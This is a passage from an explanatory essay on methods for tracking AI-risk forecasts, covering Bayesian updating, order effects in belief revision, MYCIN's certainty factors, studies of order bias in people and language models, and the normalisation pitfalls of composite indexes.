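| 30% | 34% | 35% | 54% | 55% |
| 10% | 12% | 15% | 23% | 35% |
| 2% | 2.4% | 7% | 5.3% | 27% |

Adding flat points is arguably a decent shortcut when the tally stays between 30% and 70%, but not when it starts at 2%. From there, five items worth 5 points each multiply the probability by more than thirteen, while Bayes' theorem would less than triple it. Subtracting 5 points for good news gives −3%, which is impossible. The shortcut already starts to fail around 10%, Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of the chance of human extinction.

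The formula is only an approximation for small changes, so strong evidence needs the full calculation. For the audit, with a ratio of 3, the formula gives a gain of 27 points at 50%, where the true gain is 25. At 1%, it gives 1.1 points, where the true gain is 1.9.

### MYCIN's certainty factors

MYCIN, a computer program developed at Stanford in the 1970s, diagnosed infections using rules of the form "if this evidence, then that organism". Each rule had a *certainty factor* between −1 and 1, which gave how much the evidence changed belief in the organism. Shortliffe and Buchanan, who created MYCIN, defined a positive factor as the share of the gap between the current probability and 100% that the evidence closes. With a factor of 0.7, a probability of 40% rises by 70% of the 60 points left, to 82%. A negative factor takes away a share of the current probability. This avoids one fault of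 adding flat points, because no update can take the probability above 100% or below 0%.

David Heckerman examined the definition in *Probabilistic Interpretations for MYCIN's Certainty Factors* (1986, now available as Heckerman 2013). If a probability starts at 40%, applying the factors 0.7 and then −0.5 takes it to 82% and then 41%. Applying them in the opposite order takes it to 20% and then 76%. This violates the requirement of MYCIN's creators that the order shouldn't matter.

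Heckerman kept their requirements but dropped their definition. He proved that any measure of change in belief that meets the requirements, and depends only on the probabilities before and after the evidence, must be a function of the likelihood ratio (LR). The proof also assumes conditional independence. One such function is (LR − 1)/(LR + 1), which turns the audit's likelihood ratio of 3 into a certainty factor of 0.5. Under this function, certainty factors of 0.7 and −0.5 correspond to likelihood ratios of 5.7 and 1/3, and the patient who starts at 40% ends at 56% whichever piece of evidence is applied first.

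MYCIN combined two positive factors x and y using the rule x + y − xy. Its creators offered the rule only as an approximation, but Heckerman found that it matches Bayes' theorem exactly if a positive factor x stands for a likelihood ratio of 1/(1 − x). For example, two pieces of evidence with a ratio of 3 each have a factor of 2/3. The rule gives 2/3 + 2/3 − 4/9 = 8/9, which stands for a ratio of 9, the product of the two.

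MYCIN's treatment of missing evidence was harder to justify. When it used one conclusion as evidence for another, it gave zero weight to the first being false, which is the same mistake as ignoring the audits that never appear. MYCIN still performed as well as specialists, and a separate analysis found that changing its certainty factors made little difference. Crude numbers may therefore sometimes be good enough.

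Experience with Pathfinder, a program that Heckerman and colleagues developed to diagnose 51 diseases of the lymph nodes, suggests that other methods don't always give the same answers as Bayes' theorem. The program used a method that departed from probability theory until one day his team switched it to Bayes' theorem without telling the pathologist who was testing it. After a few cases he exclaimed, "What did you do to the program? This is fantastic!" The formal test, in Heckerman (2013), *An Empirical Comparison of Three Inference Methods*, also favoured Bayes' theorem over two alternatives. The evidence is limited because it covers one field, and the pathologist who judged the answers had also supplied the program's knowledge.

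One of the losing methods multiplied likelihood ratios, as a deciban tally does, but for many diseases at once. An AI tracker with more than two outcomes could have a similar problem. Suppose three outcomes are equally likely: powerful AI that escapes control, powerful AI that stays under control, and no powerful AI. A certain kind of breakthrough has a 60% chance in each of the first two and a 10% chance in the third. The likelihood ratio for escape against the other two outcomes combined is 0.6/0.35, or 1.7. After two breakthroughs, multiplying the ratios separately for each outcome gives 60% for escape, 60% for controlled AI and 1% for no powerful AI, which adds up to more than 100%.

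The mistake is using 1.7 twice. After one breakthrough, "everything else" consists mostly of controlled AI, where breakthroughs are as common as they are with escape, so the second breakthrough has a ratio of only 1.1. The correct probability of escape is 49%. A tracker can avoid the problem by keeping a separate score for each outcome, based on how probable the news is under that outcome, and rescaling the resulting probabilities to total 100%.

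### Judging the ratios

Turing could estimate probabilities by counting letters, and the doctors could by counting patients, but someone tracking AI outcomes has to judge most of them. I. J. Good thought it must be easier to judge a likelihood ratio directly than the two probabilities behind it, at least in court, where both are often tiny. Heckerman's pathologist found the ratios much harder to judge. Judging the two probabilities is also more useful to a tracker, because they give the score for when an event doesn't happen as well as for when it does.

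Another way to estimate a likelihood ratio is to imagine starting at 50% and ask what your probability would be after hearing the news, as Heckerman suggests for certainty factors. If the answer is 75%, the likelihood ratio is 3, whatever your actual prior.

The CIA tried Bayesian updating on one-off events decades ago. *Bayes Theorem for Analysis* describes replaying past international crises, using only the evidence analysts had at the time, to see how well the method would have warned of an attack. Results were mixed. Analysts who applied the method to the Middle East reported in *Bayesian Analysis for Intelligence* that it was less satisfying there than in their two simpler studies.

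### Adding up scenarios

There is another legitimate weighted sum, and it adds probabilities themselves. If several scenarios are mutually exclusive and cover every possibility, then

P(outcome) = P(scenario 1) × P(outcome | scenario 1) + P(scenario 2) × P(outcome | scenario 2) + …

Suppose strict AI regulation has a 20% chance, patchy regulation 50% and no regulation 30%, and the chances of a deadly accident under each are 2%, 10% and 30% respectively. By the *law of total probability*, the overall chance of a deadly accident is 0.4% + 5% + 9% = 14.4%.

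The formula is the same as for a composite index, and the weights also add up to 1. But here each weight is the probability of a scenario, not a judgement of importance, and each value is the probability of the same event. If a parliament passes a strict law, the weights change because some scenarios have become more likely and others less.

The same sum works when the evidence is uncertain. Say a newspaper reports that the worrying audit exists, and we're 70% sure the report is right. With a prior of 10%, the outcome has a probability of 25% if the audit exists and 5.3% if it doesn't, so its overall probability is 0.7 × 25% + 0.3 × 5.3% = 19%. This assumes the report is evidence about the outcome only because it is evidence about the audit.

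The sum also restricts the priors. Before any report, the audit had a 24% chance of appearing, and 0.24 × 25% + 0.76 × 5.3% gives the original 10%. Someone who picked all four numbers separately would probably pick ones that don't satisfy this equation. According to Heckerman, the experts for PROSPECTOR, another early expert system, often gave inconsistent priors.

Whether a tracker matches Bayes' theorem depends on which sum it uses. Under Bayes' theorem, two conditionally independent worrying audits raise a probability of 10% to 25% and then to 50%. Someone who treated the audits as scenarios and averaged the 25% that each one supports would stay at 25%, however many more such audits came in.

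## Does the order of the news change the result?

Neither of the two basic procedures depends on the order in which the news arrives. A tally at 40 that gains 5 points for an accident and loses 3 for a safety law reaches 42 in either order. Bayesian updating multiplies the odds by each likelihood ratio, so its result doesn't depend on the order either. Suppose the prior is 10%, the worrying audit has a likelihood ratio of 3, and a safety law has a ratio of 1/2. The probability ends at 14.3% whether the audit comes first and raises it to 25%, or the law comes first and lowers it to 5.3%.

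The order of the news doesn't change the result of Bayesian updating even when the items aren't conditionally independent, as long as the ratio for the later item takes the earlier one into account. If someone leaks an audit before it comes out, the audit should get a smaller ratio than it would have had alone. If the audit comes out first, the leak should get the smaller ratio. The product of the ratios is the same either way, because under each hypothesis P(leak) × P(audit | leak) and P(audit) × P(leak | audit) both equal the probability of getting both items.

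Many tallies do more than add up points. The keeper may cap the score, rescale it, or give older news less weight, and then the order of the news can change the result.

### Caps, rescaling and decay

Each row below applies the same two news items in both orders. In the last row, rival outcomes A and B start at 50 each, and the number shown is A's share.

| Rule | Start | Up, then down | Down, then up |
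|---|---|---|---|
| Add or subtract 10, with a cap at 100 | 95 | 90 | 95 |
| Cut the old total by 10%, then add or subtract 10 | 40 | 31.4 | 33.4 |
| Close a fifth of the gap to 100, or remove a fifth of the total | 60 | 54.4 | 58.4 |
| Give 10 points to A (up) or to B (down), then rescale to a total of 100 | 50 | 49.6 | 50.4 |

The cap at 100 is the easiest source of order effects to fix. When the score is 95, a gain of 10 adds only 5 points, but a later loss of 10 counts in full. The scorekeeper can avoid this by recording the uncapped total of 105 and capping only the published number. A tally in log-odds needs no cap, since no finite total corresponds to 100%.

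The 0.8-point difference caused by rescaling grows as more items arrive. If ten items favouring A come before ten favouring B, A ends at 31%. If the same twenty items arrive with B's first, A ends at 69%. Each rescaling shrinks the points A and B already have, so earlier items end up counting for less than later ones. Bayes' theorem also rescales probabilities to total 100%, but without this problem. Multiplying A by 1.2 and rescaling gives 54.5 to 45.5, and multiplying B by 1.2 then restores 50 to 50. The order doesn't matter because each update multiplies the ratio of A to B, and rescaling divides both by the same number, which leaves that ratio unchanged. A method that adds points can avoid the problem by rescaling only once, at the end.

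Decay is harder to judge because it is sometimes right. Under Bayes' theorem, evidence doesn't lose weight with age, so an audit with a ratio of 3 in January still has a ratio of 3 in December. But some trackers describe a situation that can change. Suppose an audit leaves us 75% confident that a laboratory has weak safeguards, and that each year weak safeguards have a 10% chance of being fixed and sound ones a 10% chance of lapsing. After a year without news we should be 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 70% confident. Recent evidence deserves more weight in this case, and the rate of decay depends on how quickly we think laboratories change.

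A flat 10% cut isn't based on any such estimate. It also pulls the tally towards zero, so a quiet year always looks like good news. The problem is worse for a tally in log-odds, where zero means 50%, because someone with a prior of 2% would see the probability rise even though nothing had happened.

MYCIN's creators defined certainty factors by closing a fixed share of the gap, and the example that ended at 41% or 76% had this cause. The size of the difference has a neat formula. Let p be the starting value as a fraction, a the share of the gap that the upward item closes, and b the share of the current value that the downward item removes:

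up, then down: (1 − b)(p + a(1 − p))

down, then up: (1 − b)p + a(1 − (1 − b)p)

The bottom line minus the top line is ab, wherever the tally starts. That is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4 points, in the table, and 0.7 × 0.5, or 35 points, in the MYCIN example. Two upward items give the same result in either order, because they leave the same fraction of the gap. So order matters in this kind of tally only when some items raise it and others lower it.

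### A countdown near its ceiling

Alan Thompson has kept a running tally for years in *Alan’s conservative countdown to AGI* (Thompson, 2026). Thompson defines AGI as a machine that performs at the level of an average human, and includes physical tasks such as assembling furniture. The page lists dated news items, many with a percentage beside them. The last column of this table shows the likelihood ratio that each step would imply if the percentages were probabilities:

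| Date | News | Countdown | Implied ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2020 | OpenAI's language model GPT-3 | 20% to 30% | 1.7 |
| May 2022 | DeepMind's Gato, one model for games, chat and a robot arm | 31% to 39% | 1.4 |
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 42% to 48% | 1.3 |
| March 2025 | Google's Gemini Robotics | 91% to 92% | 1.1 |
| November 2025 | Google's "Nested Learning", for models that keep learning | 95% to 96% | 1.3 |
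| July 2026 | Gemini Robotics 2 | 97% to 98% | 1.5 |
| September 2026 | Figure's Helix 2.5, a robot that tidied 30 unfamiliar homes | 98% to 99% | 2.0 |

If the scores are read as probabilities, the six points for GPT-4 and the single point for Nested Learning represent evidence of about the same strength, while the single point for Helix 2.5 represents much stronger evidence. Because of the p(1 − p) factor, moving one point takes stronger evidence near 0% or 100%. Going from 99% to 100% would take an infinite likelihood ratio, so no news short of AGI could justify it.

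In practice, the ceiling has mostly made points rare. The countdown stood at 94% in July 2025. It stayed at 97% from January to June 2026 through six entries, including one for a robot system that cracked eggs with one hand and solved a Rubik's Cube. It has stood at 99% since September. In October, Google researchers published a follow-up to Nested Learning that learned two rare languages and kept both. Thompson called this kind of learning one of the last missing pieces but left the countdown at 99%, even though the original, less impressive idea had earned a point at 95%. If a setback later led him to subtract points, he would be subtracting from a total that leaves out everything since September.

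In fairness, Thompson may intend the number as the share of the way to AGI already covered, in which case a project can stay at 99% until the last part is done. Thompson says the last 1% depends on a robot that can do multi-step fine assembly, so a model that drives a car around cones or scores well on an exam rightly adds nothing. The order of the news wouldn't change the total on a checklist like that, since only the ticked boxes would count.

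The record doesn't look much like a checklist, however. An older list on the same page puts Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak's coffee test, in which a machine enters an unfamiliar house and makes coffee, at around 80%. The countdown was already at 92% in March 2025, but Thompson didn't declare the test met at scale until September 2026. The meaning of one more point has therefore changed, from a notable announcement in 2022 to one specific demonstration now.

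This makes the curve a poor basis for predicting a date. The page still shows four forecasts that readers made in 2023 by extending the curve to 100%. The forecast dates were January 2025, July 2025, July 2026 and October 2026, and all four have passed.

### When the evidence itself is uncertain

The order of the news can also change the result in probability theory, under the rule used earlier for a newspaper report that an audit exists. This rule, called *Jeffrey conditioning* after the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, is the same weighted sum over scenarios, with the new probabilities as the weights. *A Further Look at the Bayes Blind Spot* (2022) shows that using it amounts to assuming that the report changes only our confidence in the possibilities, not what each would mean for the outcome. *Updating Probabilities* (2014) points out that ordinary Bayesian updating is the special case in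 which one possibility reaches 100%.

In the earlier example, the audit had a 24% chance of existing, and the outcome had a 25% chance if it did and a 5.3% chance if it didn't. Suppose one newspaper reports the audit and we decide we're 70% sure it exists. Then another newspaper denies it, and we lower that to 30%. The outcome ends at 0.3 × 25% + 0.7 × 5.3% = 11%. If we apply the same two steps in the opposite order, setting 30% and then 70%, the outcome ends at 19%. The last number we set replaces the one before it, which *Uncertain Evidence in Probabilistic Models and Stochastic Simulators* (2022) describes as the later evidence overwriting the earlier.

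Order can also matter when the steps concern different but related propositions. Suppose an audit and a whistleblower's complaint each have a 30% chance of existing, with a 20% chance that both exist. Setting the audit's probability to 70% raises the complaint's to 51%. Setting the complaint's to 70% then raises the audit's to 78%. In the opposite order, the complaint ends at 78% and the audit at 70%. *Reasoning With Qualitative Probabilities Can Be Tractable* (2013) attributes this kind of order effect to the dependence between the two propositions.

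To avoid this problem, the philosopher Hartry Field proposed in 1978 that we describe each report by how much it multiplies the odds instead of by the probability it leads to. This multiplier, the new odds divided by the old odds, is the *Bayes factor*. For evidence we're certain of, it equals the likelihood ratio. The newspaper report that took us from 24% to 70% had a Bayes factor of 7.4, and the denial that took us from 70% to 30% had a factor of 0.18. If the denial comes first, it takes us from 24% to 5.5%, and the report then takes us up to 30%, the same as before. The statisticians Persi Diaconis and Sandy Zabell worked out in 1982 when Jeffrey's rule gives the same result in both orders, and Carl Wagner showed in 2002 that keeping the Bayes factors the same is enough.

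I don't think the order dependence is a defect. When we set 30% before 70%, we started from 24%, so the denial *raised* our confidence that the audit exists, which no sensible denial would do. The two sequences contain the same percentages but different evidence. "I'm 70% sure" sums up everything a person has heard so far, so its meaning changes when somebody moves it to another place in the sequence.

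The mistake is easy to make in a tracker. A panel that reviews all the evidence each year can simply publish its new number, and the old one should give way. But a keeper who writes down only "now 70%" after each report can't later reorder the reports, remove one that turned out to be false, or explain to someone with a different prior how far to move. The keeper needs the Bayes factors for that. (Whether a group updates before or after averaging its members' probabilities can also change the answer, for different reasons.)

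### How people react to sequences

Even with a sound formula, the person tracking outcomes has to judge how strong each item is, and people's judgements depend on the order in which they see the items. The best-known account of this is the belief-adjustment model, which the psychologists Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn published in its main form in 1992. In this model, people start from their current belief and adjust it for each new item. Ibrahim and Shehata (1993), in *Information Sequence, Response Mode and Asset Valuation Judgment*, describe the model's central assumption that bad news lowers a strong belief more than a weak one, while good news raises a strong belief less.

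That is essentially the rule of closing a fixed share of the gap, and it has the same consequences. With mixed news, the last item should have too much influence, which psychologists call a *recency effect*. With news that all points the same way, the order shouldn't matter. Since the difference between the two orders is ab, the effect should also grow with the strength of the items. *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993) tested the model and found a recency effect with mixed evidence, which was larger when the items were further apart. Training participants didn't remove the effect.

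Hogarth and Einhorn also predicted that the order effect would depend on when people give their answers. In tasks that are short and simple, they expected recency from people who judge after every item, and a *primacy effect*, giving too much weight to what came first, from people who judge once at the end. In complex tasks, they expected recency from both groups.

An experiment by Qiao and Lagnado (2025), reported in *Speak Last and Step-by-Step*, supports only part of this. They gave 159 people a summary of a criminal case with four pieces of prosecution evidence and four of defence evidence. People who judged after every piece put the probability of guilt at 67% on average when the prosecution evidence came last, and 48% when the defence evidence did. The order made no reliable difference for people who judged only after each set of four, which goes against the prediction for complex tasks.

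The participants also estimated how likely each piece of evidence was if the defendant was guilty and if the defendant was innocent, so Qiao and Lagnado could calculate what Bayes' theorem implied for each person. In the step-by-step group, the stated probabilities were generally close to these calculations. If people updated roughly correctly and still ended 19 points apart, the order probably affected how strong the evidence looked to them. Someone tracking AI outcomes could therefore apply Bayes' theorem correctly and still get an order effect, because the order had affected their likelihood ratios. Judging each item without looking at the current total might help, though this experiment didn't test it.

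Someone who adjusts a tally after each headline is updating step by step. The Doomsday Clock's board, which sets the time about once a year, is closer to the group that judges all the evidence together. Both situations are very different from that of mock jurors given eight pieces of evidence.

### Language models

Keepers can now ask a language model to weigh the news, so it matters whether models have the same weakness. Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, using real results from cancer biology and genetics. They gave a model a hypothesis and ten experimental results, one compelling and nine neutral, and asked for a probability. Then they moved the compelling result from position 1 to positions 4, 7 and 10 and compared the answers.

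The order of the news had little effect on the best models. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave the compelling result 0.03 decibans less weight when it came first, which is indistinguishable from zero. Claude Opus 5 gave it 0.27 decibans less, a slight recency effect that amounts to about 1.5 percentage points at a probability of 50%. This is well below the one deciban that Good thought was the smallest change people could notice. The smaller open model Qwen3 gave the result more weight when it came first, by 0.69 decibans when it answered immediately and by 0.20 when it reasoned before answering. The largest effect, 1.01 decibans, came from a version of Qwen3 that Igoe and colleagues had trained to output a probability directly. That version also made the most accurate forecasts, so a model can be accurate on average and still be inconsistent.

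The size of the updates was a much bigger problem. Every model moved further than the outcomes justified, and Qwen3 without reasoning moved about eight times as far as they justified. Igoe and colleagues also paired a supporting result with a made-up opposite of equal strength and checked whether the two weights added up, as weights of evidence should. GPT-5.6 Sol was off by 0.26 decibans, Claude Opus 5 by 1.55 and Qwen3 without reasoning by 7.54.

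The position test may understate order effects, since only one result in each list carried much weight, and people show a recency effect when strong items conflict. *Elicitation Matters* (2026) studied language models that estimate an unknown quantity from a few measurements, and included a conflicting data point in some of its sequences. The models could reach different final answers when given the same measurements in a different order. A Gaussian process, a standard statistical method for the same job, gave the same answer regardless of order.

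The order of the questions can matter too. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026), two models gave substantially different probabilities when asked for the likelihoods before the priors and posteriors instead of after them. One was GPT-4o, which is old by now.

Training can reduce the problem. *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (2026) added a term for consistency across orders to a model's training, and that consistency was what improved most. Another approach is to show the model all the evidence at once. Updating step by step and updating all at once are mathematically equivalent, but they may not be equally easy for a model. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) studied a model trained to imitate Bayesian answers and blocked parts of its access to the evidence. Accuracy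 fell by 28% when the model had to work step by step, and by 16% when it could look back at all the evidence. A keeper who relies on a model can at least shuffle the news items, ask again several times, and see how much the answers vary.

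## What happens when an indicator is rescaled or a new one is added?

A composite index can rise or fall when nothing has happened in the world, because its builder has changed the units, the range or the list of indicators. Some of this is hard to avoid, because indicators in different units need normalisation and there are many ways to do it. The OECD handbook, which the OECD wrote with the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, has a chapter on them. Four common ones are:

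- *Min-max* subtracts the lowest value in the data and divides by the range: (x − min)/(max − min). The lowest value becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1.
- *z-scores* subtract the average and divide by the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the values are. A value one standard deviation above the average becomes 1.
- *Ranking* keeps only the order, so the lowest value gets 1, the next lowest gets 2, and so on.
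- *Distance to a reference* divides each value by a chosen figure, such as a policy target or the value in a base year.

With the first three, the score of one year depends on what happened in other years.

### How a new year can reverse two old ones

Suppose an invented index has two indicators with equal weights. One is the number of serious AI incidents in a year, and the other is the number of powerful models that companies released without a safety report. Year A had 10 incidents and 2 unreported models. Year B had 6 incidents and 5 unreported models. The builder uses min-max with the minimum fixed at zero, which means dividing each number by the highest so far:

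A: 0.5 × 10/10 + 0.5 × 2/5 = 0.70

B: 0.5 × 6/10 + 0.5 × 5/5 = 0.80

So B looks like the worse year. Then comes year C, with no incidents and 20 unreported models. The highest value of the second indicator is now 20, and the builder recalculates:

A: 0.5 × 10/10 + 0.5 × 2/20 = 0.55

B: 0.5 × 6/10 + 0.5 × 5/20 = 0.43

Now A looks worse than B, although nobody has learned anything new about either year. This is called a *rank reversal*. Year C widened the second range, so each unreported model adds only a quarter as much to the score as before. If M is the highest number of unreported models so far, A's score minus B's is 0.2 − 1.5/M, which is positive when M is above 7.5. A year C with 8 unreported models would therefore have been enough to reverse the ranking.

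The other methods treat the same three years differently:

| Method | A and B before year C | A and B after year C | Year C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Min-max from zero | 0.70 and 0.80 | 0.55 and 0.43 | 0.50 |
| z-scores | 0 and 0 | 0.12 and −0.17 | 0.05 |
| Ranking | 1.5 and 1.5 | 2 and 2 | 2 |
| Distance to references of 10 and 5 | 0.70 and 0.80 | 0.70 and 0.80 | 2.00 |

Ranking happens to leave A and B tied here, but ranks can reverse too. In an example from the decision theorist Peter Fishburn, four countries are ranked on seven indicators. Three indicators put the countries in the order c, b, a, d, two put them in the order b, a, d, c, and two in the order a, d, c, b. If a first place earns 3 points, a second 2 and a third 1, country a wins with 13 points, followed by b with 12, c with 11 and d with 6. If we drop d, which came last, and score again with 2, 1 and 0 points, the order of the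 other three reverses, with c on 8, b on 7 and a on 6.

Of the four methods, only a fixed reference protects old scores from new data. However, whoever picks the reference then decides the ranking. B is ahead with a reference of 5 unreported models, while A is ahead with a reference of 10, by 0.60 to 0.55. New values can also go off the scale, as C's 2.00 does. Capping values at 1 would prevent this, but would hide the difference between 5 unreported models and 20.

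### Raw compute or its logarithm

The builder must also choose what to measure before normalising. *Compute*, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, is often tracked as a sign of how fast AI is advancing. Suppose the largest training runs in the data range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. Company X has trained a model with 10²⁶ operations and company Y one with 10²⁵. A second indicator, the weakness of each company's security, is 0.4 for X and 0.6 for Y. The two indicators have equal weights.

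| Compute counted as | X's compute | Y's compute | X's index | Y's index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw operations | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Logarithm | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.53 | 0.47 |

Company Y scores as riskier than company X with raw numbers, but the order reverses with logarithms. On the raw scale, nearly all companies score close to zero because one very large run sets the range. A doubling from 10²⁴ adds 0.001 to the compute score, while a doubling that ends at 10²⁷ adds 0.5. On the logarithmic scale, every doubling adds 0.1.

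It can be sensible to enter compute as either a logarithm or raw operations. If compute stands for what a model can do, the logarithm is probably closer, because each further improvement has tended to need a multiple of the previous compute. If it stands for electricity use, raw operations are better. But the index doesn't measure capability or electricity use directly, so the builder can't check which version is correct.

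### Why a likelihood ratio doesn't depend on the units

Rescaling an indicator doesn't change a Bayesian update. Suppose the evidence is a measurement x, and we convert it to y = g(x), where g is one-to-one, meaning that different values of x always give different values of y. If x can take only separate values, such as a number of incidents, the proof is short. "The measurement is x" and "the converted measurement is g(x)" describe the same event, so the conversion changes neither the probability of that event if the outcome is coming nor its probability if the outcome isn't coming. The ratio of these two probabilities, which determines the update, therefore stays the same.

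For a continuous measurement, we use probability densities, which give the probability per unit of x. Write f₁ for the density if the outcome is coming and f₀ for the density if it isn't. For a smooth g with a slope that is never zero, converting the units stretches or squeezes both densities by the slope of g:

density of y if the outcome is coming = f₁(x)/|g′(x)|

density of y if the outcome isn't coming = f₀(x)/|g′(x)|

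The slope depends on the units, not the outcome, so it is the same in both lines. Dividing one line by the other cancels it and leaves f₁(x)/f₀(x), the original likelihood ratio.

In the compute example, suppose we expect next year's largest training run to follow a bell curve on the logarithmic scale, with a standard deviation of a factor of 10. The curve centres on 10²⁷ operations if the outcome is coming and on 10²⁶ if it isn't. If the run turns out to be 10²⁷ operations, the two densities are 0.399 and 0.242 on the logarithmic scale, and 1.73 × 10⁻²⁸ and 1.05 × 10⁻²⁸ in raw operations. The ratio between them is 1.65 on both scales.

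The same applies to min-max scaling and z-scores, since both are one-to-one for any given range or average. It makes no difference whether the tracker stores the run as 10²⁷, 27 or 0.9, as long as the expectations are converted the same way.

That condition is easy to break in practice. Someone who assumes a bell curve for raw compute can get very different ratios from the same training run than someone who assumes one for its logarithm. But they disagree about the world, and future runs can show who was closer. New data can also justify changing the ratios. A year like C might convince us that our idea of a normal year was wrong, and we should then revise our assessments of A and B.

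*Binning*, or sorting measurements into a few categories, does change the ratio, because it isn't one-to-one. Suppose the tracker records only whether the largest run was above or below 10^26.5 operations. In the example, the chance of being above the line is 69% if the outcome is coming and 31% if it isn't, so every run above the line gets a ratio of 2.2. With the exact figures, the ratio would be 1.65 for a run of 10^27 operations and 4.5 for a run of 10^28. The binned ratio is a kind of average over the runs in the category. It is correct for someone who knows only the category, but binning loses some of the evidence.

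### Which indexes survive a change of units

Some indexes give the same ranking after a change of units. The economists Udo Ebert and Heinz Welsch worked out which ones in a 2004 paper on environmental indexes, and found that the answer depends on the type of data. They call an index meaningful if its ranking doesn't depend on arbitrary choices of unit.

Counts of incidents and operations have a true zero, so only the size of the unit is arbitrary. If the unit of each indicator can be changed separately, the only meaningful index is a *geometric mean*, which raises each indicator to the power of its weight and multiplies the results. In the three-year example, A scores √(10 × 2) = 4.5 and B scores √(6 × 5) = 5.5. Counting unreported models in dozens would divide both scores by the same number, so B stays ahead of A whatever the values for year C. Year C scores √(0 × 20) = 0, which looks far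 too low for a year with 20 unreported models.

Other data, such as temperatures in degrees Celsius, have an arbitrary zero as well as an arbitrary unit. If both can be changed separately for each indicator, the only meaningful index is one that ranks things by a single indicator and ignores the rest. The ordinary average, which most AI indexes use, is meaningful only when the indicators already share a scale, such as dollars. Normalisation is meant to supply a common scale, but the tables above show that the choice of how to normalise affects the ranking.

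The Human Development Index, a well-known index that the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) publishes for nearly every country, combines life expectancy, education and income. In 2010 UNDP replaced the ordinary average of the three with a geometric mean, mainly so that a country couldn't fully make up for poor health with high income. Another advantage is that changing the maximum used to normalise an indicator no longer affects the percentage gap between two countries, because it scales both of their scores by the same factor.

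The minimum still affects how countries compare. UNDP counts life expectancy from 20 years, so a country at 60 years gets (60 − 20)/(80 − 20), or 67%, of the health score of a country at 80. If UNDP counted from 30 years, the country at 60 would get 60%. The economist Martin Ravallion also objected that the new formula puts a very low value, in terms of income, on an extra year of life in the poorest countries. Because the formula multiplies the scores, a small rise in a very low income raises the index a lot, so a little extra money can offset a shorter life.

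### Weights and influence

An indicator's influence on an index also depends on how much its scores vary, not just on its weight. Suppose two uncorrelated indicators each have a weight of 50%, and their scores have standard deviations of 30 and 10 points across companies. The variance of the index is then 0.5² × 30² + 0.5² × 10² = 225 + 25 = 250. The first indicator accounts for 90% of it, so the ranking of companies will mostly follow that indicator. To give the two equal influence, the weights would have to be 25% and 75%.

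In 2013 Paolo Paruolo, Michaela Saisana and Andrea Saltelli (the last two also co-wrote the OECD handbook) proposed a general way to measure how much each indicator actually influences an index. For each indicator, they calculated how much the variance of the index would shrink, on average, if that indicator were held fixed. They applied the measure to six indexes, including the Human Development Index and two university league tables, and found that in many cases an indicator's stated importance differed greatly from its actual influence.

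Changing the weights often can't remove the difference, because the indicators are correlated. Suppose three z-scores have equal weights, two of them always move together, and the third is independent of them. Holding either of the two fixed removes 80% of the score's variance, while holding the third fixed removes only 20%. Raising the third's weight would equalize their influence here, but with real data and many indicators, Paruolo and colleagues often found that no set of non-negative weights would work.

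Similarly, if every company in a safety index gets a D or an F for its plans to control very advanced AI, that domain hardly affects the ranking, however much weight the builder gives it. It still affects the level of the scores, so it is useful to readers who want to know how prepared the industry is.

Under Bayes' theorem an indicator's influence comes from its likelihood ratio, so there is no separate weight to go wrong.

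### Sensitivity analysis

The OECD handbook recommends testing how much these problems matter. The builder lists the debatable choices, such as how to fill in missing data, how to normalise the indicators, how to set the weights and whether to add or multiply. In *uncertainty analysis*, a computer picks random combinations of these choices, recalculates the index for each and records how the ranking changes. *Sensitivity analysis* then estimates how much of the variation comes from each choice. The handbook applies both to the Technology Achievement Index, and also examines what happens when two of the index's indicators are removed.

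You can do the same by hand for years A and B. Once year C is added, A is ahead with min-max as long as the weight on incidents is above 27%. A is ahead with z-scores at equal weights, the two are tied with ranking, and B is ahead with references of 10 and 5. An honest builder would report that the data don't show which year was worse.

Sensitivity analysis is good practice, but few of the AI trackers seem to include it. It can show that a ranking depends on the method, but not which method is right, because the index makes no predictions that could later turn out wrong. Anyone who tracks outcomes with a probability should run the same kind of test on the likelihood ratios.

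### CSET's Future Indices

In 2020, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, built an index from forecasts and published enough detail to recalculate it. Forecasters do best on precise questions about the near future, but policymakers care about vague questions about the distant future, so the psychologist Philip Tetlock suggested asking many precise questions that together bear on a vague one. In *Future Indices*, Page, Aiken and Murdick (2020) tried a simple version of his idea on Foretell, CSET's forecasting site, which had about 1,000 registered forecasters, most of them graduate students.

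They started with three scenarios for 2025:

- *Tense Economic-Security Balance*, in which tensions between the US and China rise, the AI industry booms, and the industry and the Defense Department are deeply divided
- *Virtually Integrated*, in which tensions fall and the AI industry booms with the help of remote workers around the world
- *Domestic & Securitized*, in which tensions rise, the economy gets worse and the AI industry relies more on defense money.

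They left out a fourth scenario, with falling tensions and a declining industry, because the experts they consulted thought it unlikely. They then chose five predictors that would point towards or away from each scenario, and one or more metrics for each predictor.

For each metric they calculated a *trend departure*:

trend departure = (crowd's forecast − projection from past data) / width of the projection's 95% confidence interval

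Dividing a departure by the width of the interval normalises it, so a departure counts for more if the metric has been steady in the past. For example, the crowd expected trade between the US and China to be $505 billion in 2021, $142 billion below the projection. The interval was $156 billion wide, so the normalised departure was 0.9 in the direction of more tension.

This method of rescaling has the same weakness as min-max, in that a first shock makes the next one look smaller. In 2019, trade was $109 billion below its projection and the interval was $71 billion wide, a departure of 1.5. That year then became part of the past data and widened the interval for 2021, so a larger gap in dollars got a smaller score. Against the old interval, the 2021 departure would have been 2.0. Some widening is reasonable, since a metric that has jumped once may jump again.

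The tension predictor has four metrics. Trade scored 0.9, the share of O visas (for people with extraordinary ability) going to Chinese citizens scored 1.1, unfavourable American opinion of China scored 0.5, and Chinese flights into Japanese airspace scored 0, for an average of 0.6. Page and colleagues note that someone who cares most about trade could give it a weight of 50%, the flights 10% and the other two 20% each, which would raise the average to 0.8. The change is modest, and tension is rising with either set of weights.

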